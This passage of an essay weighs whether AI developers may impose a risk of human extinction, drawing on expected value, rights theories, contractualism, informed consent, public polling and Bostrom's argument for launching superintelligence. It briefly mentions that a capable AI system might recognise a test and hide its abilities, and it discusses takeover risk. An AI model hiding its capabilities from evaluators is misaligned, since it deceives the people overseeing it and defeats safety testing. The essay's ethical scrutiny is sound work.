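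Counting future people makes the expected loss larger. Bostrom has estimated, on assumptions that Häggström calls conservative, that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk to that many people amounts to ten billion expected deaths, more than the present population. Häggström leaves future people out of his case against the developers because he thinks it is needlessly complicated to argue about people a million years away when people alive today are in danger.

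He is also reluctant to let the figure of 8,000 settle the question, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. This resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such calculations are sound. But this doubt helps only a developer who thinks the risk is tiny, and a 10% chance is not tiny.

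Hansson has a different objection, which applies at any probability. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. The law will save about 100 lives a year, because chance variations average out over many accidents. Extinction happens once or not at all, so the "8,000 deaths" will be either none or eight billion. Hansson points out that some disasters, such as nuclear war, are so large that they would not average out even if people made every decision in the world by expected value. This removes one of the main reasons to follow expected value, though a consequentialist could still think it is the best available rule for a single gamble.

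Expected value also leaves out how much of the risk each person bears. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 people nearby to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death each. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he does not, so sending him in minimises expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him.

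Nobody is in the repairman's position with AI, because everyone would die in the same catastrophe, including the developers. But the benefits would not go to everyone. People who believe in rights object that an expected-value calculation lets an investor's gains help to outweigh a danger to a farmer who gets nothing.

### A right not to be put at risk

If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a risk of violating someone's right counts as violating it. If any risk counts, nobody may drive through a town. Hansson observes that such a strict right would make human society impossible.

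A defender of rights could say that imposing a risk on someone violates their rights only above some probability. Nozick found this unconvincing because traditional theories of rights set no such minimum for harm. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights despite the trivial loss, so it is hard to see why a trivial probability should be different. One can reply that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm. Even so, a theory of rights does not specify the threshold, so its defenders need some other basis for setting it.

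A theory of rights may not need an exact limit on acceptable risk to address the higher estimates of AI risk. If a motorist has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing somebody this year, in a town of 100,000 people who are equally likely to be the victim, each resident's chance of being killed by that motorist is one in a billion. A 10% risk of death from AI is 100 million times greater. A limit high enough to allow it would also allow someone to load one bullet into a ten-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder and fire at a stranger. But without a more exact limit, the theory gives no clear answer to a developer who sincerely puts the risk at one in a million.

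Hansson proposes treating the right not to be exposed to risk as a default that other considerations can sometimes override, and adds that overriding a right does not cancel it. Drivers may put pedestrians at some risk, but they still have to maintain their brakes and carry insurance. Similarly, a developer that was justified in building advanced AI could still owe the people at risk whatever protection it can provide. Even someone who accepts that the AI may be built therefore has a reason to support a commitment to protect people.

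### A fair exchange of risks

To work out when the right can be overridden, Hansson begins with the rule that a risk is acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. He rejects this rule because it lets a factory endanger its neighbours as long as enough people elsewhere benefit. He then tries the opposite extreme, that nobody may put a person at risk unless that person gains more than she risks. This would again rule out nearly all driving, since a pedestrian gets nothing from a stranger's trip to the shops.

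Hansson allows for driving by treating it as an exchange of risks. A pedestrian accepts the risk from other people's cars and may drive her own in return, which leaves everyone better off. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while people far away live near the factory that makes what she does buy. He therefore considers treating any risk to a person as acceptable if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

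That is still too permissive, because a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were barely better off than they would be outside it. In its final form, Hansson's rule allows a risk only if it is part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person exposed, so that she gets a fair share of what the system produces. He offers it as a preliminary proposal that needs more precision.

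AI development does not currently meet this test. A farmer who has never used an AI system bears the same risk as Altman, but she can't build a superintelligence and expose him to it in return. She would have to get something else in exchange, such as new medicines or a share of the wealth. Developers expect those benefits to spread widely, and they may be right, but the farmer, unlike investors, has no claim to them. Developers could answer part of this objection by binding themselves to distribute the gains.

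Sharing would not be enough if the risk were anywhere near 10%, because the farmer's share would have to be worth a one-in-ten chance of losing her life. Also, after a fatal car crash, the roads stay open and everyone else continues to benefit from them, whereas extinction would end the arrangement that was supposed to compensate people for the risk.

Hansson's rule would also require a developer to justify exposing this particular farmer to the risk, whereas an expected-value calculation would require it to show that the risk is acceptable overall. Benefits to other people would not count as a justification under his rule.

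### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists also ask for a justification to each individual. Some judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, and others judge it *ex post*, by the complaints of the people who end up losing. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of contractualism, began with the *ex post* approach. He later changed his position and credited Johann Frick, whose argument he had seen in an earlier version of *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

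*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out in detail one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children would die if doctors used it.

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The vaccine that paralyses a leg gives her 8, while the risky one gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Her parents would choose the risky one, as would every other child's parents. Frick concludes that the doctors should use it, because they could tell each child that they had done what was best for that child. On the *ex post* approach they should not use it, because some child will almost certainly die,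 and that child has a much stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

Both approaches give odd results when everyone would die together. If we judge a risk by each person's prospects, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is no worse for the farmer than a one-in-a-million chance of dying alone in an accident. Contractualists do not add people's complaints together, so they count neither the 8,000 expected deaths nor the end of humanity when comparing the two risks. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the farmer has a serious complaint against AI development, but a patient who will soon die without an AI-designed treatment may have a stronger complaint against stopping it.

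The *ex post* argument against the risky vaccine depended on the near certainty that some child would die. But a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that there will be no victims. A contractualist who disregards victims who will probably never exist would have to allow the gamble. One who gives full weight to every possible victim's complaint would forbid driving as well as AI. Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes this as a general dilemma. Contractualists who judge by outcomes struggle to justify most public policy, and it is unclear how those who judge by prospects would differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysts.

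Rüger thinks contractualists should reject Frick's approach because it gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in boxes and will either kill the hostage in the last box or leave the other 25 with lasting but fairly minor disfigurement. If the boxes are transparent, a contractualist saves the person in the last box. If they are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the last box, so Frick's view allows the killing. Rüger does not see why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent. His objection has less force against a gamble with extinction, where the uncertainty is about whether people will die and not about which people. It would apply to an AI catastrophe that killed only some people.

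Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, combines risk and outcome differently, counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with. This seems closer to what is objectionable about the AI case. People who have to live with a 10% chance of being killed have a complaint now, and would still have one even if the disaster never came.

Compensation makes many everyday risks easier to accept. An injured pedestrian, for example, can claim on the driver's insurance. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand cannot explain why victims are owed compensation. Since nobody could collect compensation after extinction, a developer has to provide in advance whatever protection it owes people.

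### The Faust parameter

None of these theories gives an exact probability at which a developer has to stop. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then doing safety research at OpenAI, suggested that people could each name their own. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

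Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. This version also counts gains in medicine, wealth and protection from other dangers, so someone with Aaronson's curiosity might accept more than 2% in exchange for all of these benefits. Häggström does not give his own number, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits.

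A Faust parameter is a limit on risk, not an estimate of it. Some readers confused the two, so in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* Aaronson also gave an estimate. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured continuing, "with extreme caution". One commenter on his first post thought that no reasonable estimate of doom could be below about 30%, in which case Aaronson's own limit would require a halt.

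The larger difficulty is that one person's willingness to accept a risk doesn't justify imposing it on others. Scharding (2020) objects to fixed risk thresholds in contractualism because people differ in how much risk they accept, so some could reasonably reject any given threshold. Scharding proposes using the population's average attitude to risk instead. That is fairer than using a developer's own attitude, but it still imposes more risk on cautious people than they would accept. In a discussion on Häggström's newsletter, one participant said they would accept a 1% risk of extinction for AI's benefits and would seriously consider 20%. Another replied that people should at least be asked first.

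Even a risk limit that everyone accepted would allow a large total risk if developers applied it separately to each release. A promise to keep each model below 1% has the same problem. If each of *n* releases has an independent probability *p* of killing everyone, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% each, 35 releases carry a total risk of about 51%. To limit that total to 2%, developers would have to keep each release to about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700.

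The risks from different AI releases are not independent. Developers train and test their models in similar ways, so a single mistake could affect many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. If their failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion, but it is higher because the same fire could destroy them all.

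Shared causes make failures tend to happen together. This makes disaster more likely than the simple calculation suggests for the valves, because all three have to fail, but less likely for AI releases, because one failure is enough. If all 35 models were safe or deadly for exactly the same reason, the total risk would be 2%. At the other extreme, if no two disasters could happen together, it would be 35 × 2% = 70%.

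The possibility that the risks from different releases are not independent is less reassuring than it looks if a developer checks its risk limit again before each release. The developer then estimates the chance that the new model will kill everyone, given that the earlier ones did not. If that chance is 2% each time, the total risk over 35 releases is 51% whether or not the risks are independent, because people have to survive each release in turn.

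If the risks of different releases have shared causes, then after ten safe releases a developer could reasonably think an eleventh of the same kind is less dangerous than the first. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, and the safety of a system too weak to take over the world is poor evidence about one that could. A 2% limit on the risk of each release also lets a developer respond to a lower estimate by building something more dangerous, until the estimate is back at 2%. Most releases may carry far less risk than that, but a limit on each release doesn't keep the total risk low, so developers would need to share a limit on the total.

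### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists had to decide once before whether to go ahead with something that might kill everyone. Before the first atomic bomb test, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the heat could set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not. Häggström recounts that three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, looked into it more closely because so much was at stake. They found that the heated air would lose more energy as radiation than nitrogen nuclei would release by fusing, so any reaction should die out.

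They still did not claim certainty, and their report ends by recommending more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström presents this as the state of knowledge when the project went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945. But the report he cites is dated 1946, so the people in charge can't have read it before the test. It is better evidence that some doubt remained a year later than of what the leaders knew at the time of the test.

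The leaders of a secret US Army project, run by General Leslie Groves, made the decision to run the test. People elsewhere could not object because they had never heard of it. The air did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. This doesn't prove that the leaders were right to proceed. Hansson imagines an engineer who sends a heavy load across a bridge that had a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, most people would still think she acted wrongly.

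Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a view that might excuse the leaders of the Manhattan Project more easily. On this view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on the objective risk they face, not on what the decision-maker knows. Since the objective risk of ignition was zero, nobody would have had a complaint about it. But the leaders did not know the risk was zero, so they could not have used this view to decide what to do. AI developers are in the same position. Whether today's training methods would give a superintelligence dangerous goals may already be settled, and a developer who puts the chance at 10% is reporting that they don't know the answer.

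Häggström finds a close parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research into the risks. OpenAI released the model anyway. The similar wording proves little, since scientists often end their reports by asking for more research. The Los Alamos physicists also had a stronger case for going ahead than today's developers do. They could calculate the risk from known laws of physics, and their consensus was that disaster was very unlikely. AI developers have no comparable calculation, and some of their senior researchers put the danger at 10% or more. The developers' tests are also less trustworthy, because a capable AI system might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

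## Consent of the people put at risk

Consent can make it acceptable to do dangerous things to people that would otherwise be wrong. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed to it, but the same operation without that agreement would be an assault, however skilful the surgeon. One simple complaint against AI developers is that they never asked for the consent of the people they put at risk.

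*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) calls putting people at risk without their consent a form of tyranny. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, yet they let the heads of AI companies make larger claims about their own products. Torres also recalls that in 2016 Altman was planning a publicly elected board to help govern the technology, but the public does not elect OpenAI's board today.

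### Informed consent in medicine

Doctors used to decide for their patients because they assumed they knew best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how medicine replaced this practice during the 20th century with a rule that put patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on human beings, set the rule for research: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential".

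A patient's consent counts only if the doctor has given her the relevant information, she understands it, and she is free to refuse. She doesn't have to justify a refusal, and doctors must respect it even if she has no medical training and they all think an operation would save her.

To meet this standard, an AI developer would have to tell each person how large the risk might be and why experts disagree about it, check that they understood, and stop if anyone refused. Some developers have published their risk estimates, which meets part of the first requirement. But a farmer who reads that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% has no way to refuse. A developer who decides for her that the prospect of new medicines justifies the risk, and goes ahead, is acting like the doctors who used to decide for their patients, except that she never came to the developer for treatment.

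### A veto for eight billion people

Häggström doubts that the medical rule of informed consent can work for large engineering projects. If everyone affected had a veto, one villager could stop a dam even if its chance of bursting were one in a billion, and the technical progress that has made people richer would end. Without a veto, some people would bear a risk they had refused. Hansson thinks an arrangement without vetoes should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

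Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, is perhaps the closest parallel to superintelligence. Some scientists have proposed adding sulphate particles to the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which would affect everyone on Earth. Wong explains in *Consenting to Geoengineering* why nobody could get informed consent for such a project. People could not opt out, nobody can ask future generations, and scientists cannot inform people about effects they don't understand. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for geoengineering, researchers should "ideally" get the prior informed consent of those affected, "wherever possible". A similar rule for superintelligence would require very little, since asking everyone is never possible.

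Informed consent also starts from a finished proposal. The doctor designs the operation, and the patient accepts or declines it. People might instead want AI companies to build something different, such as systems that design medicines but cannot do much else. Torres quotes a friend, Monika Bielskyte, as saying, "You cannot design for. You must always design with." Following this principle would mean involving people much earlier than a consent form does, although it wouldn't settle who decides when those people disagree.

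Perhaps humanity could consent as a group, though Wong regards proposals for group consent as controversial. According to an abstract on social network data in *The 13th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2021), a group can consent only if it is a sufficiently unified agent. A company or a tribe with its own council may qualify, but humanity has no council and no agreed way of making decisions.

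Another proposal would give each person a say in proportion to what they have at stake. This works well enough for a decision about an airport, where a family that would lose its house has more at stake than a passenger who would save an hour. It doesn't help with the risk of extinction, because everyone's life is at stake and everyone therefore has the strongest possible claim to a veto. A patient who will die without an AI-designed treatment could also claim a veto over a decision to stop development.

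But the objection that vetoes would block all progress is weaker for AI than for most technologies. It is a good reason not to let each villager veto a very safe dam, but not a reason to deny people a veto over a one-in-ten chance of being killed. If each person could veto only projects whose own builders put that person's chance of being killed above one in 1,000, railways and power stations would have gone ahead. Among eight billion people somebody would always refuse, so this limited veto would in effect ban projects above the limit. A developer who thinks the risk is one in a million can therefore reasonably say that individual consent is too much to ask, but one who shares Hubinger's estimate cannot use that excuse.

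### Whether anyone could be informed

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks that nobody could give informed consent to the building of superintelligence. People have to understand what they are agreeing to, and he argues that nobody can explain or predict what such a system would do. In his view, building one is an experiment on human subjects that could never be ethical, even if all eight billion people agreed to it.

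His premise comes from his technical work. According to Scientific American, he found in a 2022 paper that people cannot understand how AI works now or predict what it will do, even though it is still far short of superintelligence. The article also says that such systems are impossible to control, which many alignment researchers would dispute. The argument about consent depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can predict them yet.

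But people agree to unpredictable things all the time. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy himself gives Facebook as an example. It began as a way for students to find dates and, he says, "now it destroyed democracy". If unforeseeable effects made consent invalid, nobody could have consented to joining Facebook. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can give valid consent even though neither they nor the doctors know what it will do to them, because the volunteers know that its effects are unknown.

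A person could agree to the uncertainty about superintelligence in the same way, if someone told her honestly that expert estimates of the danger run from almost nothing to well over 10%. But she would lack the volunteer's protection. Researchers test a drug on animals first, start with small doses and let volunteers leave the trial, whereas nobody could leave a world with a hostile superintelligence. So Yampolskiy's argument shows that consent would need a much better explanation of the danger than anyone can now give, but not that consent is impossible. In medicine, a doctor who cannot get a patient's valid consent to an experiment has to leave the patient out of it.

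### Asking voters

Häggström accepts that individual vetoes are impractical, but he still wants developers to have democratic consent from the population at large. He would want this even if there were no danger of extinction, because successfully building advanced AI would also upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. That consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who were well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

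Wong describes a less demanding version by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer. They hold that a decision about geoengineering is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Citizens then don't have to approve each decision themselves, just as they don't vote on each new power station.

No such institution exists for AI. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Its president supports the race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." His support does not give developers the public's permission, because Americans did not elect him in 2024 on the question of whether to accept a chance of extinction.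 Even a vote on that question could not have given consent on behalf of people in other countries.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) urges American voters to take control from the AI companies. It compares these voters to the passengers on a plane hijacked by terrorists on 11 September 2001, who voted before they tried to retake it. The comparison is meant to make a different point, but it also illustrates the problem of consent. The passengers could consult everyone whose life they were about to risk, whereas American voters are only a small part of the group that superintelligence would endanger. India alone has more than four times as many people as the United States. *AI eye-opener*, an editorial on Coxon's resignation in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, calls for internationally negotiated limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but the paper's readers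 have no vote on what American companies build.

The limits of national democracy are a weaker objection to stopping AI development than to approving it. A town doesn't need to consult the next town before it forbids its residents to store explosives, but it can't authorise them to store explosives on the boundary. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could impose these measures on companies on American soil without putting foreigners at risk of death, though it could not stop a foreign laboratory from continuing.

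A treaty would represent more people than one country's law, but many of the governments that signed it would be unelected. A world referendum would still leave out children and future generations, and the minority who voted no would have to take the risk anyway. Democracies already impose deadly risks on people who voted against them, for example when they raise a speed limit. But those people can campaign to lower it again, and rising deaths may help them win. If a majority accepts a risk of extinction and humanity dies out, nobody will be left to reverse the decision. That is a reason to require much more than 51%, and a defender of rights would say that no majority is large enough to justify a 10% risk.

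### What informed people would accept

If asking everyone is impractical, developers could try to work out what people would say. Doctors do this in emergencies, operating on unconscious patients because almost anyone in that position would want them to. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. John Rawls used a version of it to justify political principles by asking what rational people would choose under fair conditions.

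Wong reports two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. First, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and others questioned whether an agreement that nobody made can bind anyone. If fair conditions and good reasons justify a project, a developer can appeal to them directly, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Second, reasonable people have incompatible ideas of a good life, so there may be no single answer to what they would accept. Someone dying of cancer and a healthy parent of two small children could understand the danger of AI equally well and still disagree about whether a 10% risk is acceptable.

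The unconscious patient is also a poor model for humanity, because most adults can say whether they consent. If she wakes up and refuses the operation, the doctor can't justify operating by saying that an ideally rational patient would have agreed. A developer has an extra reason to be cautious about concluding that people would consent, since it profits from that conclusion.

American rules for emergency research let doctors test a treatment without consent on unconscious people whose lives are in danger, but only if existing treatments are unsatisfactory and the new one may help those same patients. The researchers must also consult the local community in advance, publish their plans and have an independent committee monitor the results. So when doctors can't get consent, they owe patients more protection than usual. Informed people might disagree about whether to accept superintelligence,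 but nearly all would want outside checks and a binding point at which development stops. Hypothetical consent is therefore better used to choose protections than to justify building AI. A developer that can't get consent could commit to those protections.

Using a chatbot to draft a letter is poor evidence that someone accepts a chance of extinction, because she would face the same danger if she closed her account. Developers might still argue that hundreds of millions of people have agreed to the risk by using chatbots, a form of agreement that Wong calls implied consent. Risk managers have used implied consent to infer that people who accept one technology would accept another with a similar level of risk. This inference assumes that experts can measure both risks on the same scale and that people's values don't change between settings. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever measures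 the risks.

### Paying people for the risk

Wong, Tom Douglas and Julian Savulescu also argue in a 2014 paper (abstract in CO₂-removal News) that the challenges of compensating people harmed by geoengineering are less serious and less novel than some people believe, because climate change already raises them. A farmer who loses a harvest to a change in rainfall can be compensated and plant again. But extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so AI developers would have to pay people beforehand for bearing the risk.

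Whether the industry could afford to pay everyone for their consent depends on the size of the risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each person would accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, a one-in-a-million chance would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion for eight billion people, which the industry could probably find. A 10% chance would cost $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion in total, roughly 70 times what the world produces in a year. The real price would be higher still, because most people who would take $1,000 for the one-in-10,000 risk would not take $1 million for a 10% chance of death.

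Paying people for a risk also doesn't mean they consented to it. If a stranger puts $1,000 in someone's letterbox and then endangers her life, she can object that she never agreed to that price. Compensation can make a small risk fairer, and it could help people who lose their jobs to AI, but it cannot substitute for consent when someone would have refused any amount.

### What people say when asked

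In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticizes companies for pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

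The Statement avoids some of the problems with informed consent. It gives the public as a whole a veto without giving one to each individual. Its demand for scientific consensus partly answers Yampolskiy, because people would know much more about what they were agreeing to. As in medicine, the project does not go ahead unless people agree. But the Statement does not specify how many people have to agree, in which countries, or how anyone would find out. A developer that wanted to turn the Statement into a commitment would have to settle those points in advance, because otherwise it could later declare that the public had bought in.

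According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed by November 2025, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, about one for every 112,000 people worldwide. The list shows that opposition crosses political lines, but it can't be used to estimate how common opposition is because the signatories chose themselves.

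The organisers' polling of Americans is more informative about that. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the letter, copied out the main results. They show that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the 64% as agreement with the Statement itself. That goes a little too far, since people can want proof of safety without wanting a public veto.

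The results may also depend heavily on the wording. Few people will say they want "unregulated" development of anything dangerous, so 5% probably understates support for going ahead under some rules. "Proved safe" could mean no risk to one person and a one-in-1,000 risk to another. The poll doesn't show whether people would accept a specific probability of extinction in exchange for specific benefits, which is what a developer would have to ask them.

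Even a perfect poll could not authorise a developer to proceed. People answer in a few minutes, usually without studying the subject, and they know their answers won't decide anything. If a survey found that 90% of patients would accept a certain operation, a surgeon still could not perform it on one of the other 10%. But polls can be evidence against a developer's claim that the public would agree if asked. If 64% of Americans want proof of safety first, a developer without that proof can't assume they consent.

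### Technologies that nobody voted on

Companies sold the first cars and spread electricity and the internet without asking everyone they would affect, so people who object to AI on grounds of consent need to explain why it is different. One answer is that carmakers did not think there was a one-in-ten chance that cars would kill everyone. Another is that the public got a say in cars only later, and getting consent that way depends on people surviving the early mistakes. Towns limited the speed of cars, and governments required licences and seat belts after many people had died.

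Some philosophers also deny that a refusal is always final. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that others can override consent to solar geoengineering as the climate crisis worsens and governments are slow to act. A developer might argue the same about AI and disease. But an emergency usually justifies overriding a refusal only when there is no safer way to help, and whoever wants to override it should not be the only judge of that. A company racing to build superintelligence meets neither condition if more limited AI could find many of the same medicines.

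A halt would also leave some people worse off without their consent, including patients whom AI-discovered treatments might have saved. Consequentialists see no difference in principle between these patients and the people whom AI would endanger, but most other people do. A chemist who gives up work on a promising drug doesn't need permission from everyone who might have taken it, so a developer that stops voluntarily wrongs nobody by failing to ask.

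A law that stops every developer is harder to defend to those patients, because it stops people who are willing to help them. Legislators would owe them a justification, and could weaken the patients' complaint by banning only superintelligence and still allowing medical AI. They could also lift the ban if it proved mistaken, though too late for anyone who had died in the meantime. Nobody could reverse a decision to build a system that then killed everyone, so it is more important to ask people before building it than before halting development.

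## The argument that the living stand to gain from the gamble

Defenders of AI development can argue that a halt would harm everyone, not just today's patients, because everyone alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. If AI could bring about that improvement, the gamble might be in the interest of the people it puts at risk.

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. In it, Bostrom sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive now. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, describes the paper as a bit of a shock, because Bostrom's earlier work on human extinction helped to found longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Häggström adds that Bostrom still believes in the danger and does not want AI to replace humanity.

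### Counting only the people who exist

On the person-affecting view, what matters is how well life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway, not how many people come to exist. The view is appealing partly because most people don't think a couple harm anybody by deciding not to have a child. The child might have had a happy life, but nobody exists who missed out. Similarly, on this view, extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not harm the later generations who would never be born.

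Nicholas Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reason to think that the phrase "will exist anyway" adds almost nobody to the people already alive, though it seems to include the next generation. If a person's parents had conceived at a slightly different moment, they would have had a different child. AGI would change when people meet and have children, so before long hardly anyone born in a world with AGI would also have been born in a world without it. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive.

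How long a delay can be justified depends greatly on whether we count future people or only the living. If 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, as Bostrom once estimated, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. About 62 million people die each year, so if their deaths were the only harm from delay, it would be worth waiting more than a million years for that reduction. But someone who counts only the living could not justify waiting even two years, because about 124 million of them would die in that time and the lower risk would save only 80 million in expectation.

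The person-affecting view has consequences that many people reject. Suppose everyone alive could have one extra year of good life on condition that no one else was ever born. Someone who held the view and thought people cared only about their own lives would have no reason to refuse. Bostrom does not claim that the view is correct. He has defended studying it on its own because it might be one part of a more plausible ethics, and because governments already do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future.

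### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks opponents of superintelligence are wrong to compare building it to playing Russian roulette, as they often do. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette survives, but people will still die if they refuse to build superintelligence. About 170,000 die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

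Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. If she does nothing, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small chance of dying each day. A bypass operation could kill her immediately, but if it works she will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could also give everyone longer, healthier lives by speeding up medical research until doctors can cure all diseases and reverse ageing. It might also help people avoid wars and engineered pandemics.

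His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, L₁ the number they would have if the launch went well, and *p* the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Without a launch, people can expect L₀ more years. With one, they have a probability of 1 − *p* of getting L₁ years and otherwise get nothing, so they can expect (1 − *p*) × L₁. Launching therefore gives people a longer expected life if

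(1 − *p*) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently *p* < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom uses 40 years for L₀ and 1,400 for L₁. Since 40/1,400 is about 0.03, launching is better than never launching if the risk is below about 97%.

He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. This slightly understates how long people have left, because a 30-year-old has already survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. But using 45 years would still give a limit of about 97%.

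The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08% a year. If people's risk of dying stayed at 0.07% a year, they would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). This assumes that medicine stops ageing completely, that everyone gets the treatment, and that the world stays as safe as a rich country is today for more than a thousand years. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

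If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that L₁ was 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still far above 10%. A 10% risk would be too high by this measure only if superintelligence added less than about four and a half years to the average life. The argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone living for centuries.

But the average doesn't show who gets the extra years. If one person in 100 got 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, the average would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years. The limit would then be about 25%, and 99% of people would be risking their lives for the benefit of the other 1%.

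Decker reaches a similar conclusion without a model. He writes that extinction "is simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But a murder also only brings a death forward, and the victim still loses the years he would otherwise have lived. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life to extinction. Decker also thinks that death does not harm the dead, because they experience nothing. If he is right, preventing deaths is valuable only because it lets people have more good experiences. Extinction would take good experiences away too, so he still needs something like Bostrom's comparison of the years people might gain with the years they might lose.

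Decker thinks defenders of rights cannot object to the gamble without hypocrisy, since people put each other at risk whenever they drive or pass on the flu. Once they start arguing about how much risk is too much, he says, they have accepted consequentialism. This doesn't follow. The law sets a numerical alcohol limit for drivers, but a drunk driver can't escape it by showing that his journey would do more good than harm. Hansson's rule about fair exchanges of risk also allows ordinary driving without adding up everyone's benefits.

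### Launching now or waiting

People could launch superintelligence later instead of now or never, just as the heart patient could wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom devotes most of his paper to how long people should wait.

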